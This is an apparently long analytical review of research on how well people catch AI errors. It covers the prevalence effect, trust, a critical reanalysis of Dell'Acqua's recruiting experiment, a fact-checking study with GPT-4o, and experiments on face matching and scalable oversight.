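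In the fourth row, the clerk catches more than eight of the ten errors but also reverses 157 correct marks. She makes more wrong decisions than with the stricter threshold, but if each miss is as bad as 99 false alarms, the harm is equivalent to about 314 false alarms instead of about 894. So a 90% miss rate might be sensible for taxi receipts but disastrous for fraud. The company can also make false alarms less harmful by letting the clerk send suspicious claims to a colleague instead of reversing them. A false alarm then takes up only a few minutes, so she should flag more claims.

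### Do people adjust for the right reasons?

A stricter standard can be best, but people don't necessarily adopt the best one. *False Feedback Increases Detection of Low-Prevalence Targets in Visual Search* (2012) suggests that people follow a simpler rule and try to make about as many misses as false alarms. By this rule, the clerk with a d′ of 2 would miss 16% of the errors when half of the marks were wrong, about 39% when 10% were wrong and about 68% when 1% were wrong. At 10% and 1%, the clerk would still miss fewer errors than with the standard that minimises wrong decisions.

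Fleck and Mitroff's results suggest that people can also be too strict about what they report as a target. The researchers told participants that it was imperative not to miss anything, as in airport security. At 2% prevalence, someone with a d′ of 3.7 who considered misses and false alarms equally bad would do best by missing about 20% of the targets. Participants who could not correct themselves missed 31%. The 20% figure is rough because it uses group averages and ignores the value of finishing sooner, but people who took the instruction seriously should have missed less than 20%.

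The stakes do have some influence. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when those targets earned a larger reward than common ones. But when reward and frequency conflicted, frequency had the stronger effect. Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* offers the explanation that we have little voluntary control over this part of searching, so reminding ourselves that a rare target is important doesn't help much. If that is right, an employer can't assume that a clerk will become more willing to flag cases just because she knows that fraud is expensive.

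Caruso and colleagues also found a larger shift in studies that gave people feedback after every image on whether they had been right. When targets are rare, people are mostly told that "absent" was correct. Caruso and colleagues also describe experiments that found the opposite when people sorted items into categories without feedback. As one category became rarer, people broadened it to include more items.

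Nobody tells the expense clerk which marks were wrong, so the effect might be weaker for her than in many laboratory experiments, and she might even start to find fault with marks that she used to accept. But people can also learn that errors are rare by being told so. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and non-cancerous ones. The students received no feedback after practice, but the experimenters told them before each block how common cancerous cells would be. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. A company that tells its clerks that the AI is 99% accurate is likewise telling them in advance that errors will be rare.

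Adding more people didn't solve the problem either. Epping and colleagues took the majority verdict of seven students on each image, and at 10% prevalence the majority missed even more cancerous cells than the average student did. Voting cancels out mistakes that differ from person to person, but here rarity had pushed everyone in the same direction. (They went on to run a field experiment on ways to counter this in labelling work.)

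### Rarity, trust and time on task

The prevalence effect, trust in a machine and the decline of attention over a long watch can all lower the share of errors people catch. They usually occur together in a real job, but they are separate effects and need different tests.

Trust is a belief about the source of the answers, and the people in the baggage experiments had no machine to trust. But a clerk may trust an AI because of its reputation before she has seen how often it fails. Researchers could separate the effects of trust and rarity by giving people identical claims and marks, and telling some that a well-tested AI had made the marks and others that a trainee had. Errors would be equally rare for both groups, so a difference between them would come from trust.

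People's opinions of a machine don't necessarily follow its error rate closely. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), people rated an AI that sometimes failed to notice people in images. They rated it lower when it failed in more than two images than when it failed in two, but it made no difference whether it failed in three or ten. Caruso and colleagues, by contrast, found a roughly linear relation between the difference in target frequency and the change in criterion. The tasks are too different to compare directly, but they give no reason to expect that a person's rating of an AI will show how much evidence she has come to need before reporting an error.

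Mackworth's observers got worse over time even though the pointer skipped a step just as often as before. They were also waiting for signals that vanished at once, whereas a baggage image or a mammogram stays on the screen until the person moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out. An observer whose attention lapses for a moment can therefore miss a skipped step entirely, while someone reading a mammogram can still find the tumour when their attention returns. When Wolfe and Van Wert raised and lowered the frequency of targets in a wave, people's criterion for reporting a target changed with it. Tiredness doesn't explain this, because it would not have gone away when targets became common again.

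A break may therefore restore a tired clerk's attention, but errors will be just as rare when she returns. If she trusts the AI too much, correcting her opinion of it may help, but she may still need more evidence to call a mark wrong than she did when errors were more common.

### Experiments with an AI's own errors

Very few recent experiments have varied only how common an AI's errors were and counted how many of them people caught. The idea that the prevalence effect applies to AI supervision therefore rests mostly on an analogy with tasks like baggage screening. The analogy is reasonable. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring an AI as a signal detection task, in which a supervisor looks for cues that something has gone wrong. But a gun in a bag is visible, whereas people may have to work through the case to find an AI's error, such as a missing step in an argument or a misread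 clause.

Some experiments vary the number of errors but don't test whether people would notice the next one. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) compares people who saw an AI make one, three or five errors, and uses their bids to measure how willing they then were to use it. That is a good way to study trust, but it doesn't measure error detection. The train study has the same limitation because it measured ratings.

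*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tested how well people supervised an AI agent that sometimes left a defect in its work without any visible sign of failure. When such a task came directly after a visible failure, people found and resolved 12 of 24 defects. When one correct task came in between, they resolved only 1 of 11. The numbers are small, and the study compared how recently people had seen a failure, not how often the agent failed. If the result holds up, it would be another reason rare errors are harder to catch, because the more accurate an AI is, the longer people usually go without a failure to put them on guard.

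## What did the recruiting experiment do, and what did it find?

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had professional recruiters screen job applications with the help of AIs of different accuracy. He reports that recruiters whose AI was right 85% of the time judged applicants less accurately than those whose AI was right 75% of the time. He concludes that an organisation may sometimes need a worse AI to get the best results from people and AI together, and he offers a mathematical model of why. His data clearly show that recruiters spent longer on each application when they had the less accurate AI, but the evidence that they also made better decisions is much weaker.

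### The task

Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters with at least a year's experience through an online platform for freelancers. He paid them for an hour at their usual rate, which averaged about $40, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The job advertisement described a consultancy helping a large organisation with its hiring, so the recruiters had reason to treat the work as an ordinary contract.

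Each recruiter judged 44 applications for a software engineering job, one at a time, and decided whether to call the applicant for an interview. The screen showed the applicant's name and buttons that each opened one part of the application, such as education. The instructions told recruiters to consider only mathematical ability, and they could select as many applicants as they liked.

The "applicants" were people who had taken the OECD's survey of adult skills, which includes a mathematics test. Dell'Acqua therefore knew how good each was at mathematics, and he counted a decision as right if it put the person on the correct side of a set threshold. Employers can rarely check their hiring decisions this way, because they don't find out how the rejected applicants would have done.

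He randomly assigned the recruiters to four groups of 45 or 46. One group had no AI, and another received perfect predictions, which were the right answers. The other two had real algorithms, one with 85% accuracy (Dell'Acqua's "Good AI") and one with 75% (his "Bad AI"). Both came from an experiment in *Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020), where about 400 machine learning engineers each built an algorithm to predict mathematical ability from the same survey. The 85% AI was the best of these algorithms, and the 75% AI combined two from the middle of the field.

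Dell'Acqua told each group in the instructions how accurate its AI was. Recruiters then practised on twelve applications and learned after each one whether they had been right. They did the first four without an AI and the other eight with their assigned AI. They got no feedback on the remaining 32 applications, and only these counted in the results. Dell'Acqua excluded 19 recruiters who failed an attention check, leaving 162 recruiters and 5,184 decisions. Of these recruiters, 81 had one of the two imperfect AIs, so the main comparison is between two groups of about 40 people.

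After each decision, recruiters rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Dell'Acqua combined the decision and the rating into a score from 1 to 10. Correct decisions scored 6 to 10, and wrong ones scored 1 to 5. More confidence raised the score for a correct decision and lowered it for a wrong one.

### The results

The table adds each group's estimated difference from the unaided recruiters to the unaided average.

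| Group | Followed the AI | Right decisions | Score with confidence (1–10) | Seconds per application | Clicks per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 | 8.1 |
| 75% AI | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 | 8.7 |
| 85% AI | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 | 8.2 |
| Perfect predictions | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 | 8.1 |

Recruiters followed the more accurate AIs more often, as they should. Compared with having no AI, the weaker AI raised the share of right decisions by 3.1 percentage points and the better AI raised it by 2.1. At that difference, three recruiters judging 32 applications each would together make about one more right decision with the weaker AI. If the two AIs had the same effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about half the time (p = 0.52).

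Of the two gains, only the one from the weaker AI is statistically significant, which can make the gap between them look more certain than it is. Based on the p-value, the data are compatible with anything from a lead of about four points for recruiters with the weaker AI to a lead of about two points for recruiters with the better one.

The better AI was ten points more accurate than the weaker one, but even at the top of this range, it made the recruiters' final decisions only about two points more accurate. The recruiters missed out on most of the improvement, even if the better AI didn't make their decisions worse.

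Dell'Acqua's case that recruiters with the better AI were worse off depends on the score that includes confidence. The weaker AI raised that score by 0.29 points and the better AI raised it by 0.08. The difference has a p-value of 0.06, or 0.05 when he also adjusts for the recruiters' experience and their accuracy on the first four practice cases.

Even this 0.21-point gap must come mostly from differences in confidence rather than better decisions. Turning a wrong decision into a right one adds at most nine points to the score for that application, when the recruiter is extremely confident both times. One extra right decision per hundred applications therefore adds at most 0.09 points to the average, less than half of the gap.

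The recruiters with the weaker AI may have been better at knowing when they were right, or they may just have felt surer of everything. Someone who is right three times out of four gains more from added confidence on the right decisions than she loses on the wrong ones, so she scores best by always rating herself extremely confident. If the weaker-AI group's ratings were about 0.3 of a step higher on right and wrong decisions alike, that and the one-point difference in decisions would produce the whole gap in scores. People who have spent an extra ten seconds on an application might well feel that much surer about it.

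### Who changed how they worked?

The difference in time is much larger, and the statistical evidence for it is much stronger. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about 30 seconds on each application, while those with the better AI spent about 19. Dell'Acqua interprets this as a sign that recruiters with the better AI were paying less attention.

The unaided recruiters took 20.2 seconds. The group with the better AI was only 1.4 seconds faster, a difference well within the margin of error. Almost all of the gap between the two AI groups therefore comes from extra work by the group with the weaker AI. If the better AI had made people less careful, they should have worked noticeably less than people who had no AI.

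Recruiters who spent 19 seconds with an AI may have given slightly less time to the application itself than this comparison suggests, because they also had a recommendation to read and consider. But their clicks suggest that they still looked at the application. The unaided recruiters clicked about 8.1 times per application, and those with the better AI clicked about 8.2 times. The group with the weaker AI clicked about 8.7 times, which was not significantly more.

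Recruiters with the weaker AI apparently opened about as much of each application as everyone else but spent longer on it. They may have been trying to decide whether to believe the AI when it disagreed with them. That is a kind of checking, but it differs from looking at evidence that others skipped.

There is even less evidence that the recruiters with perfect predictions stopped paying attention. They had been told that the AI was right in more than 99% of cases, yet they clicked as often as people working alone and overruled the AI on about 15% of applications. They were wrong every time they overruled it, so their accuracy was 84.8%, about the same as the 85%-accurate AI would have achieved on its own.

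None of the groups was short of time, since an hour for 44 applications allows more than 80 seconds for each. The recruiters also had no second task. According to Parasuraman and Manzey's account, people in this position should show little complacency, and the times for the better-AI group fit that prediction quite well.

### Did recruiters learn to work with the weaker AI?

According to the paper's abstract, recruiters with the weaker AI learned to interact with it better and improved their performance. Dell'Acqua splits the 32 applications into two halves, so this claim can be checked.

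Recruiters with the weaker AI were 3.3 points more accurate than unaided recruiters in the first half and 3.1 points more accurate in the second. For recruiters with the better AI, the advantage rose from 1.9 to 2.5 points. Unaided recruiters' accuracy rose from 70.9% to 73.8%. All four groups did somewhat better in the second half, and those with the weaker AI did not improve more than the rest. The paper calls the differences between the halves minimal.

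Recruiters may have learned to use the AI during the eight practice cases, before measurement began. But comparing the two halves shows no sign that they kept learning afterwards.

However, the extra effort faded. Recruiters with the weaker AI spent 12.5 seconds longer per application than unaided recruiters in the first half and 7.8 seconds longer in the second. Their accuracy held up, so they may have become more efficient, or the extra seconds may never have contributed much. Since the effect on working time shrank by more than a third within 32 applications, it would be risky to assume that a weaker AI would keep people working harder for months.

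Dell'Acqua also claims in the abstract that experienced recruiters drove the results. Recruiters counted as experienced if they agreed that they had considerable experience in the field, and 72% did. The weaker AI raised experienced recruiters' accuracy by 3.1 points, compared with 0.4 points for the less experienced. Perfect predictions helped experienced recruiters less, raising their accuracy by 10.9 points, compared with 16.8 points for the less experienced.

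Dell'Acqua's explanation is that experienced people rely more on their own judgement, which helps when the AI is poor and hurts when it is excellent. This is plausible, but the less experienced group had only 49 recruiters, about a dozen for each version of the AI. Going by the paper's standard errors, neither of these differences between experienced and inexperienced recruiters is statistically significant. The tables also don't show how often each experience group followed the AI, so the explanation is an inference from their accuracy.

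### Would the AI have done better alone?

In *Human-AI collaboration*, a blog post about the experiment, Jason Collins (2024) points out that the 85% accurate AI would have done better alone than recruiters did with either imperfect AI. Recruiters who used that AI were 74% accurate. Those who used the weaker AI were 75.4% accurate, so their changes helped about as often as they hurt. Collins concludes that it would be better to take recruiters out of simple prediction tasks like this than to find ways to make them pay attention.

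For every thousand applications, recruiters with the 85% AI overruled it on about 261, but it made only 150 errors. Even if they caught every error, at least 111 of those changes were for the worse. Their main problem was overruling an AI that was better than they were too often, which is close to the opposite of paying too little attention.

Dell'Acqua gives two reasons for keeping people involved: applicants can tailor their CVs to get past an algorithm, and a recruiter may know things about the job or the applicant that the algorithm doesn't. Neither reason carried much weight in this experiment, because the applications came from survey data, so nobody had written one to fool an algorithm, and recruiters were told to consider only mathematical ability. A job where people have something to add would better test whether a good AI stops them from adding it.

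Dell'Acqua also tries to show more directly that following the AI reduced accuracy. He compares the groups with the two imperfect AIs and attributes the difference in their accuracy to the difference in how often they followed the advice. He finds no significant effect on the yes-or-no measure and a negative but only marginally significant effect on the score that includes confidence.

But this method works only if the choice of AI affects accuracy just by changing how often people follow its advice. In this experiment, it also changed the quality of the advice and how long people spent on each application. So we can't use the estimate to work out what would have happened if recruiters with the 85% AI had followed it more often. If they had followed it every time, they would have been right 85% of the time.

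### Words, numbers and a marginal p-value

Collins also notes that the descriptions the two groups read differed in wording as well as in the accuracy figure. One group read that the better AI had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and that the "vast majority" of its recommendations were correct. The other read that the weaker AI had performed "well" and made "some" mistakes, and that a "large majority" of its recommendations were correct. Collins suspects that recruiters took little notice of the numbers and that the wording may have mattered more.

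Practice is unlikely to have corrected a misleading first impression. Over eight cases, an AI that is right 85% of the time makes 1.2 errors on average, and one that is right 75% of the time makes 2. A recruiter could hardly tell them apart from so small a difference, so she would have had to rely largely on the instructions.

If Collins is right, an employer might get the extra effort by describing a good AI more modestly rather than making the AI worse. The experiment can't show whether this would work, because every recruiter with the 85% AI read the more flattering description. Testing it would take at least two more groups, each using one AI with the other AI's description.

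His last criticism is about the evidence that the weaker AI led to better assessments. He considers the treatment weak and the p-value is right at the conventional threshold, so he doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate. He is more optimistic about the difference in time, which seems reasonable because the evidence for it is much stronger.

Dell'Acqua writes that he registered both measures of accuracy before he contacted any recruiters, which would make it harder to pick the more favourable one afterwards. But the registration was under embargo when he wrote the paper, and Collins could not check it in December 2024.

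Nobody seems to have published a replication, and the paper doesn't appear to have come out in a journal. Dell'Acqua's doctoral dissertation, *Artificial Intelligence in Organizations* (2022), has a chapter on the same subject. He works at Harvard's HBS AI Institute, whose later article *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* still cites the 2022 working paper. The article calls the results "clear and striking" and does not mention how uncertain the difference in accuracy is.

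Other retellings go further and contradict the results. Recruiters with the high-quality AI were right slightly more often than recruiters with no AI, but a passage Collins quotes from Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* says they made worse decisions than those with a low-quality AI "or no AI at all". The version of Mollick's account on Big Think adds that the recruiters with the high-quality AI "blindly followed" its recommendations and did not improve over time. They overruled the AI on about a quarter of the applications, and their accuracy rose from about 72.8% in the first half to 76.3% in the second.

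### How many of the AI's errors did they catch?

Dell'Acqua doesn't report what share of each AI's errors the recruiters caught, but his averages allow a rough calculation. A recruiter makes a right decision when she either follows a right recommendation or catches an error. Each time she follows the AI, she either follows a right recommendation or misses an error. So her right decisions minus the times she followed the AI equals the errors she caught minus the errors she missed.

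In a thousand applications with the 85%-accurate AI, recruiters made about 744 right decisions and followed the AI 739 times, so they caught about 5 more of its errors than they missed. The AI made 150 errors, so they caught about 78 and missed about 72. With the 75%-accurate AI, they made about 754 right decisions and followed it 531 times, a difference of 223. It made 250 errors, so they must have caught about 237 and missed about 13. With both AIs, the recruiters' remaining overrides were wrongful.

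| | 85% AI | 75% AI |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated catch rate | 52% | 95% |
| Estimated wrongful override rate | 22% | 31% |
| AI errors missed per 1,000 applications | 72 | 13 |
| Right recommendations spoiled per 1,000 applications | 184 | 233 |
| Wrong final decisions per 1,000 applications | 256 | 246 |

At first sight, these results support Dell'Acqua much more strongly than anything in his paper. The catch rate was nearly twice as high with the weaker AI, and sampling error of perhaps ten points either way in each group could not explain the difference. Final decisions were about equally accurate in both groups because recruiters with the weaker AI also replaced more of its correct recommendations with wrong decisions.

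But a catch rate of 95% is suspiciously high. Without help, recruiters were right about 72% of the time. With the 75% AI, they were apparently right on 95% of the applications where its advice was wrong, but on only 69% of those where its advice was right. Ten more seconds of careful thought should help with both kinds of application, not make people nearly perfect on one kind and leave them slightly below the unaided average on the other.

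Another odd result is that the recruiters followed the 75% accurate AI's recommendations on only 53% of applications. A recruiter who ignored the AI and was right 72.3% of the time, whether or not the AI was right, would still agree with it on about 61%, because both are usually right.

One possible explanation is that the weaker AI made its mistakes on applications that people find easy. Applications seem to have varied widely in difficulty. Dell'Acqua's regression, which accounts for differences between applications, explains about 42% of the variation in whether decisions were right. Neither the AIs nor the recruiters' backgrounds could plausibly explain most of that.

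The two AIs also came from different engineers. Cowgill and colleagues found that programmers' errors were correlated within demographic groups, so algorithms by two men, for instance, tended to make similar mistakes. They had also given most of their engineers training data that did not represent the population, which can make an algorithm misjudge particular kinds of people. Because the experiment used only one algorithm at each level of accuracy, nobody can separate the effect of how often an AI errs from the effect of which applications it gets wrong.

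If this explanation is right, the 52% catch rate doesn't have to mean that recruiters were inattentive either. The best of 400 algorithms probably made most of its mistakes on hard cases, such as people whose education is a misleading guide to their mathematical ability. Unaided recruiters might also have got about half of those cases right.

But if the weaker AI made all 150 of the better AI's errors plus 100 easier ones, the easier errors can't fully explain why recruiters caught a larger share of the weaker AI's errors. Even if recruiters caught all 100 easier errors, they would have had to catch about 137 of the shared 150, or 91%, to reach the estimated total. Recruiters with the better AI caught only 52% of those errors. So either the two AIs mostly erred on different applications, or recruiters were more alert to errors with the weaker one.

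The other explanation is that the coefficients can't be treated as simple averages. They come from a regression that adjusts for other things, and the AI's accuracy on the 32 applications that counted may have differed from its accuracy on all 44. If the weaker AI was right on only 70% of those 32, for example, its estimated catch rate falls to 87%. The estimate for the better AI would stay close to half, because it depends mostly on 744 and 739 being nearly equal.

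The group that saw perfect predictions provides one check on the method. For that group, following the AI and being right are the same thing, so the two estimates should match, and they do (84.9% and 84.8%). This suggests that the method is sound in principle, but it doesn't test the figures for the imperfect AIs. Those figures are open to doubt because recruiters were told that both imperfect AIs had made their mistakes on close calls. If that was true, those applicants were near the threshold, and recruiters should have found them hard to judge too.

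The unaided recruiters' decisions could resolve most of this uncertainty. If the unaided recruiters were right on about 95% of the applications that the 75%-accurate AI got wrong, almost anyone would have spotted its errors, and the difference in catch rates is weak evidence about attention. If the unaided recruiters were right on far fewer, having an AI of doubtful quality made recruiters better at finding its errors, and Dell'Acqua would have much better evidence for his explanation than the one-point difference in accuracy.

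## Do other experiments with AI advice find the same?

Other experiments found, as Dell'Acqua did, that people put in less effort when the AI seems more dependable, but they don't show that this makes final decisions worse. In the largest experiment, people spent less time on cases where the AI's confidence was high, and they decided those cases more accurately than the ones where it was low. They would have been even more accurate if they had accepted the AI's answers.

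### Less work on the confident cases

In 2024, the economists Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky asked about 3,500 Americans to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true or false (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2025, revised August 2026). Each screen showed a statement, an AI's estimate of the probability that it was true, and a link to a Google search. Participants gave their own probability, which counted as "true" if it was above 50%, and then saw the right answer. They earned 35 cents for each right judgement, and greater accuracy raised their chance of winning another $20.

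The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o without internet access. Agarwal and colleagues *calibrated* its estimates, so that 80% of the statements it rated 80% likely to be true really were true. They explained this to participants and tested whether they had understood. Participants could therefore tell from each estimate how likely the AI was to be wrong, from one time in twenty at 95% to half the time at 50%. The AI's reliability varied between statements, whereas in the recruiting experiment it varied between recruiters.

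Agarwal and colleagues measured effort by how long people spent on a statement, whether they clicked the search link, and whether they said they had used an outside source. In the first round, people took 47 seconds per statement on average. They took about 40% less time when the AI rated a statement certain to be true than when it gave the statement a 50% chance of being true, and the other two measures fell similarly.

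Some of that difference could arise because the statements an AI is sure about are also easier for people. The second round helps to rule this out, because people saw the AI's estimates for some statements and not for others. Among statements that the AI rated alike, the table compares those shown with the AI's estimates and those shown without them.

| AI's estimate that the statement is true | Change in time when people saw the estimate | Change in use of outside sources |
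|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | −4.4 seconds | −7.4 points |
| 25% to 75% | −1.0 second | −2.9 points |
| Above 75% | −7.0 seconds | −10.6 points |
| All statements | −3.7 seconds | −6.4 points |

Fact-checkers who saw an uncertain estimate worked almost as long as those who saw none, but those who saw a confident estimate were noticeably quicker. This is better evidence that people relax than the recruiting experiment, because the fact-checkers who saw a confident estimate clearly did less than they would have done alone.

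Doing less on these statements may well have been sensible, and it did little harm. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how often people would have been right if they had gone only by the evidence they found themselves. Seeing the AI's estimates lowered this rate by 0.1 percentage points across all statements, well within the margin of error, and by 2.7 points for statements the AI was fairly sure were false. However, this calculation includes only lost effort that shows up in the three measures, so it leaves out any effect of people spending just as long on a page but reading it less critically.

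### Checking less and still overruling the AI

First-round participants were right 73.5% of the time when they saw the AI's estimates, about the same as the 73.3% the AI would have managed alone. They did much better than the AI on some statements and worse on others. When the AI gave 50%, they were right 62% of the time. They would have been right more often by always following the AI when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%.

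So people gave the AI too little weight on the same statements they put less effort into. People can search less without trusting the AI more, because how much to search and how much to believe the results are separate decisions. For example, suppose the AI gives a statement a 90% chance of being true. A participant searches quickly, finds a page that seems to contradict the statement, and answers "false". She has searched less than usual but still trusted a hasty search over an estimate that is right nine times out of ten.

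She might do this because she underrates the AI or because she overrates her own evidence. Agarwal and colleagues found that the main reason was people overrating their own evidence. Participants were wrong about 29% of the statements they called definitely false and 16% of those they called definitely true. People who had not used an outside source were the most overconfident. In the researchers' model, correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting people's view of the AI would raise it by only 0.1.

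The effect is easiest to see in odds. Suppose that half the statements are true and that the AI gives one of them an 80% chance of being true, or odds of 4 to 1 in favour. The participant's own search gives odds of 2.5 to 1 against it. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, she should divide 4 by 2.5, which leaves odds of 1.6 to 1 in favour, and answer "true".

Agarwal and colleagues also fitted a simple model in which people raise each set of odds to some power before combining them. An ideal reasoner would use a power of 1 for both, but the participants behaved as if they used 0.8 for the AI's odds and 1.6 for their own. These powers turn the AI's 4 into about 3.0 and the participant's 2.5 into about 4.3. The combined odds are now 0.7 to 1, so she answers "false".

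Professionals may make a different mistake. In an earlier study of radiologists, which Agarwal and colleagues cite, the corresponding powers were 0.26 for the AI and 0.87 for the radiologist's own reading, so the radiologists gave their own evidence about the right weight but largely disregarded the AI. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs are more open to advice but overrate themselves. This is only a guess, since it rests on one study of each group. Both mistakes lead people to overrule a good AI too often, as Dell'Acqua's recruiters did.

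### Automating some cases and leaving the rest to people

The second round tested several ways of dividing the work. In two of them, the AI decided the statements it was confident about and people decided the rest. The figure for the AI alone is a calculation, and the other figures come from the second round.

| Who decides | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| People, without seeing the AI's estimate | 68.9% |
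| People, seeing the estimate | 72.3% |
| People, seeing one of only three possible estimates | 72.5% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, people otherwise without its estimate | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, people otherwise with its estimate | 74.9% |

The last arrangement did best. The AI decided every statement it rated below 33% or above 69%, and people decided the others, a little under half. This beat the AI alone by 1.6 points, so people were still useful. Averaged over all statements, including those nobody looked at, human work fell from about 45 seconds per statement to 20.

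Showing people the AI's estimates for the remaining statements added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that almost all the benefit comes from giving each case to either a person or the AI, whichever is better at it, rather than having both work on it. If people must make every decision, though, they should see the estimates, because these raised their accuracy by about 3.5 points.

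This suggests that an organisation worried about relaxed checking could take people off the cases where their checking does more harm than good, instead of trying to keep them alert on every case. But then nobody would catch the AI's errors on those cases, and the plan depends on its estimates staying calibrated. Agarwal and colleagues could adjust the estimates because they had the right answers, but an employer who never learns how rejected applicants would have performed can't do that. The ranking in the table also treats all errors as equally bad.

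Agarwal and colleagues also used their data to test whether a vaguer AI could have led to better decisions. Suppose the AI rates one statement at 50% and another at 90%, while a vaguer AI would rate both at 70%. The vaguer AI can help only if people are right more often on two statements rated 70% than on one rated 50% and one rated 90%. That could happen if a rating of 90% made people so careless that they wasted the extra information. They found no sign of this. In the arrangement with three possible estimates, people were right about 64% of the time when the AI's estimate was 57%, 73% when it was 24%, and 78% when it was 81%.

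They then projected what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, which matched the database's labels on 86.4% of statements when it could search the web. If people responded to its estimates as they had to GPT-4o's, 83.0% of their decisions would be right, up from 74.1% with GPT-4o on the same sample. People would decide much better with the more accurate AI, but they would be about three points less accurate than the AI alone. If the statements were divided between people and the AI in the best way, people would decide 13.9% of them, and overall accuracy would be less than half a point higher than the AI's alone.

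GPT-5.6 Sol may be more accurate than that. The researchers examined 20 of its apparent errors and attributed 12 to wrong or ambiguous labels in the database. If the same share of its other apparent errors came from bad labels, its real accuracy could be as high as about 95%.

No one has tested this projection on people. It also leaves out an important part of the worry, because it assumes that people respond to an estimate of 90% the same way however often their AI is confident. GPT-4o was often unsure, so participants regularly had to think for themselves. Someone whose AI is confident nearly every time might get used to agreeing with it, and after a month might respond to an estimate of 90% quite differently.

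### What people learn from errors and accuracy figures

People can also judge an AI by the errors they have seen it make. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis and colleagues showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI to draw a diagram from a written description. The AI failed in 10%, 30% or 50% of these attempts. Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI on more diagrams, and would earn 50 cents for each one it drew correctly. A computer picked a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the price and used the AI. Under this rule, people do best by bidding exactly what they think the chance is worth.

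The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. If people had assumed that the AI would keep failing at the rate they had seen, the chance would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents. Bids therefore fell with more errors, but by less than a third as much as these values, and people who had seen the best AI undervalued it most. The comparison is rough because participants wrote the descriptions themselves in the second part, so their success depended partly on their own skill, and because ten attempts give only limited evidence of how often an AI fails. Whether the AI had failed on simple or complicated diagrams made no significant difference, although the researchers had expected failures on simple ones to put people off more.

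Two experiments on face matching come closer to showing whether people who expect fewer errors also miss more of them. In face matching, people decide whether two photographs show the same person, much as a border guard does with a passport. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) describes both experiments. Carragher and Hancock gave people two AIs with very different accuracy, and they relied more on the better one even when nobody told them which it was. Fysh and Bindemann started with a round in which the AI was always right and people got feedback on how well they had done. Afterwards, people relied on the AI more and made more mistakes when it was wrong. This resembles what Bainbridge expected of operators whose automatic controls had worked well for a long time.

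Kokje and colleagues changed only what they told people about the AI. Their 94 participants judged 192 pairs of faces in four blocks, one of them without AI. In the other three, the screen gave the AI's accuracy as 95%, 70% or unknown, but the AI was the same each time and was about 93% accurate. Participants did better with the AI than without it in all three blocks, and the differences between the three were not statistically significant.

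In the recruiting experiment, the better AI also had the more flattering description, so we can't separate their effects. Here the AI stayed the same and only the description changed. Judging from the odds ratios that Kokje and colleagues report, a typical participant caught about 73% of the AI's errors on a typical pair of faces when it was described as 95% accurate, and about 79% when it was described as 70% accurate. Participants also accepted slightly more of its right answers with the 95% description. The direction of these differences fits Collins's suspicion about the wording, but the AI made only 14 errors across all the pairs, and chance could explain the difference in errors caught (p = 0.19). If describing a good AI more modestly helps, this experiment suggests that the benefit is small.

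He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023) explained an AI's stated accuracy with familiar analogies before people used it to predict loan outcomes. Analogies can make a percentage easier to understand, but people still did not rely on the AI appropriately. The researchers suspect that people relied on it too little because they overestimated their own ability at the task. Agarwal and colleagues arrived at the same explanation in a different way, which makes it more credible.

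A confidence score for each case is probably more useful than a single figure for the whole system, because it shows people which cases to check. Fregosi, Vicente Holgado and colleagues gave 184 people logic puzzles and found that well-calibrated confidence scores made their decisions 20% more accurate. Warning people about badly calibrated scores is less helpful. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), such a warning helped people notice the problem, but they then trusted the AI so little that their decisions were no better.

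### How many errors get past people who are trying to find them?

The next two experiments kept the AI's accuracy fixed. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) study *scalable oversight*, the search for ways people can check AIs that know more than they do. They told participants that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They first answered alone and then questioned an AI for as long as they liked, typically about seven minutes per question. The researchers had tested the AI on the questions beforehand and chose each person's four so that it was right on exactly three.

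People were right 55% of the time alone and 71% of the time after talking to the AI, but the AI alone would have scored 75%. Recchia and colleagues also report that people gave the right answer 72 times when the AI's original answer was wrong. There were 192 such cases, one per person, so people caught about 38% of the AI's errors. The overall accuracy implies that they also rejected about 18% of its right answers.

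| | Cases | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's original answer right | 576 | about 473 | about 103 |
| AI's original answer wrong | 192 | 72 | 120 |

Participants caught 38% of the errors. Tossing a coin would have caught half, so the conversations evidently talked some people into wrong answers. Even 38% overstates how often people saw through the AI's errors. In 20 of the 72 cases counted as caught, the AI switched to arguing for the right answer during the conversation, so the participant had no error to catch. In a few others, people seem to have pressed the wrong button or learned nothing useful. Participants reached the right answer by catching the AI in a contradiction, piecing together what it told them, or both in only 40 cases, about one in five of all the errors.

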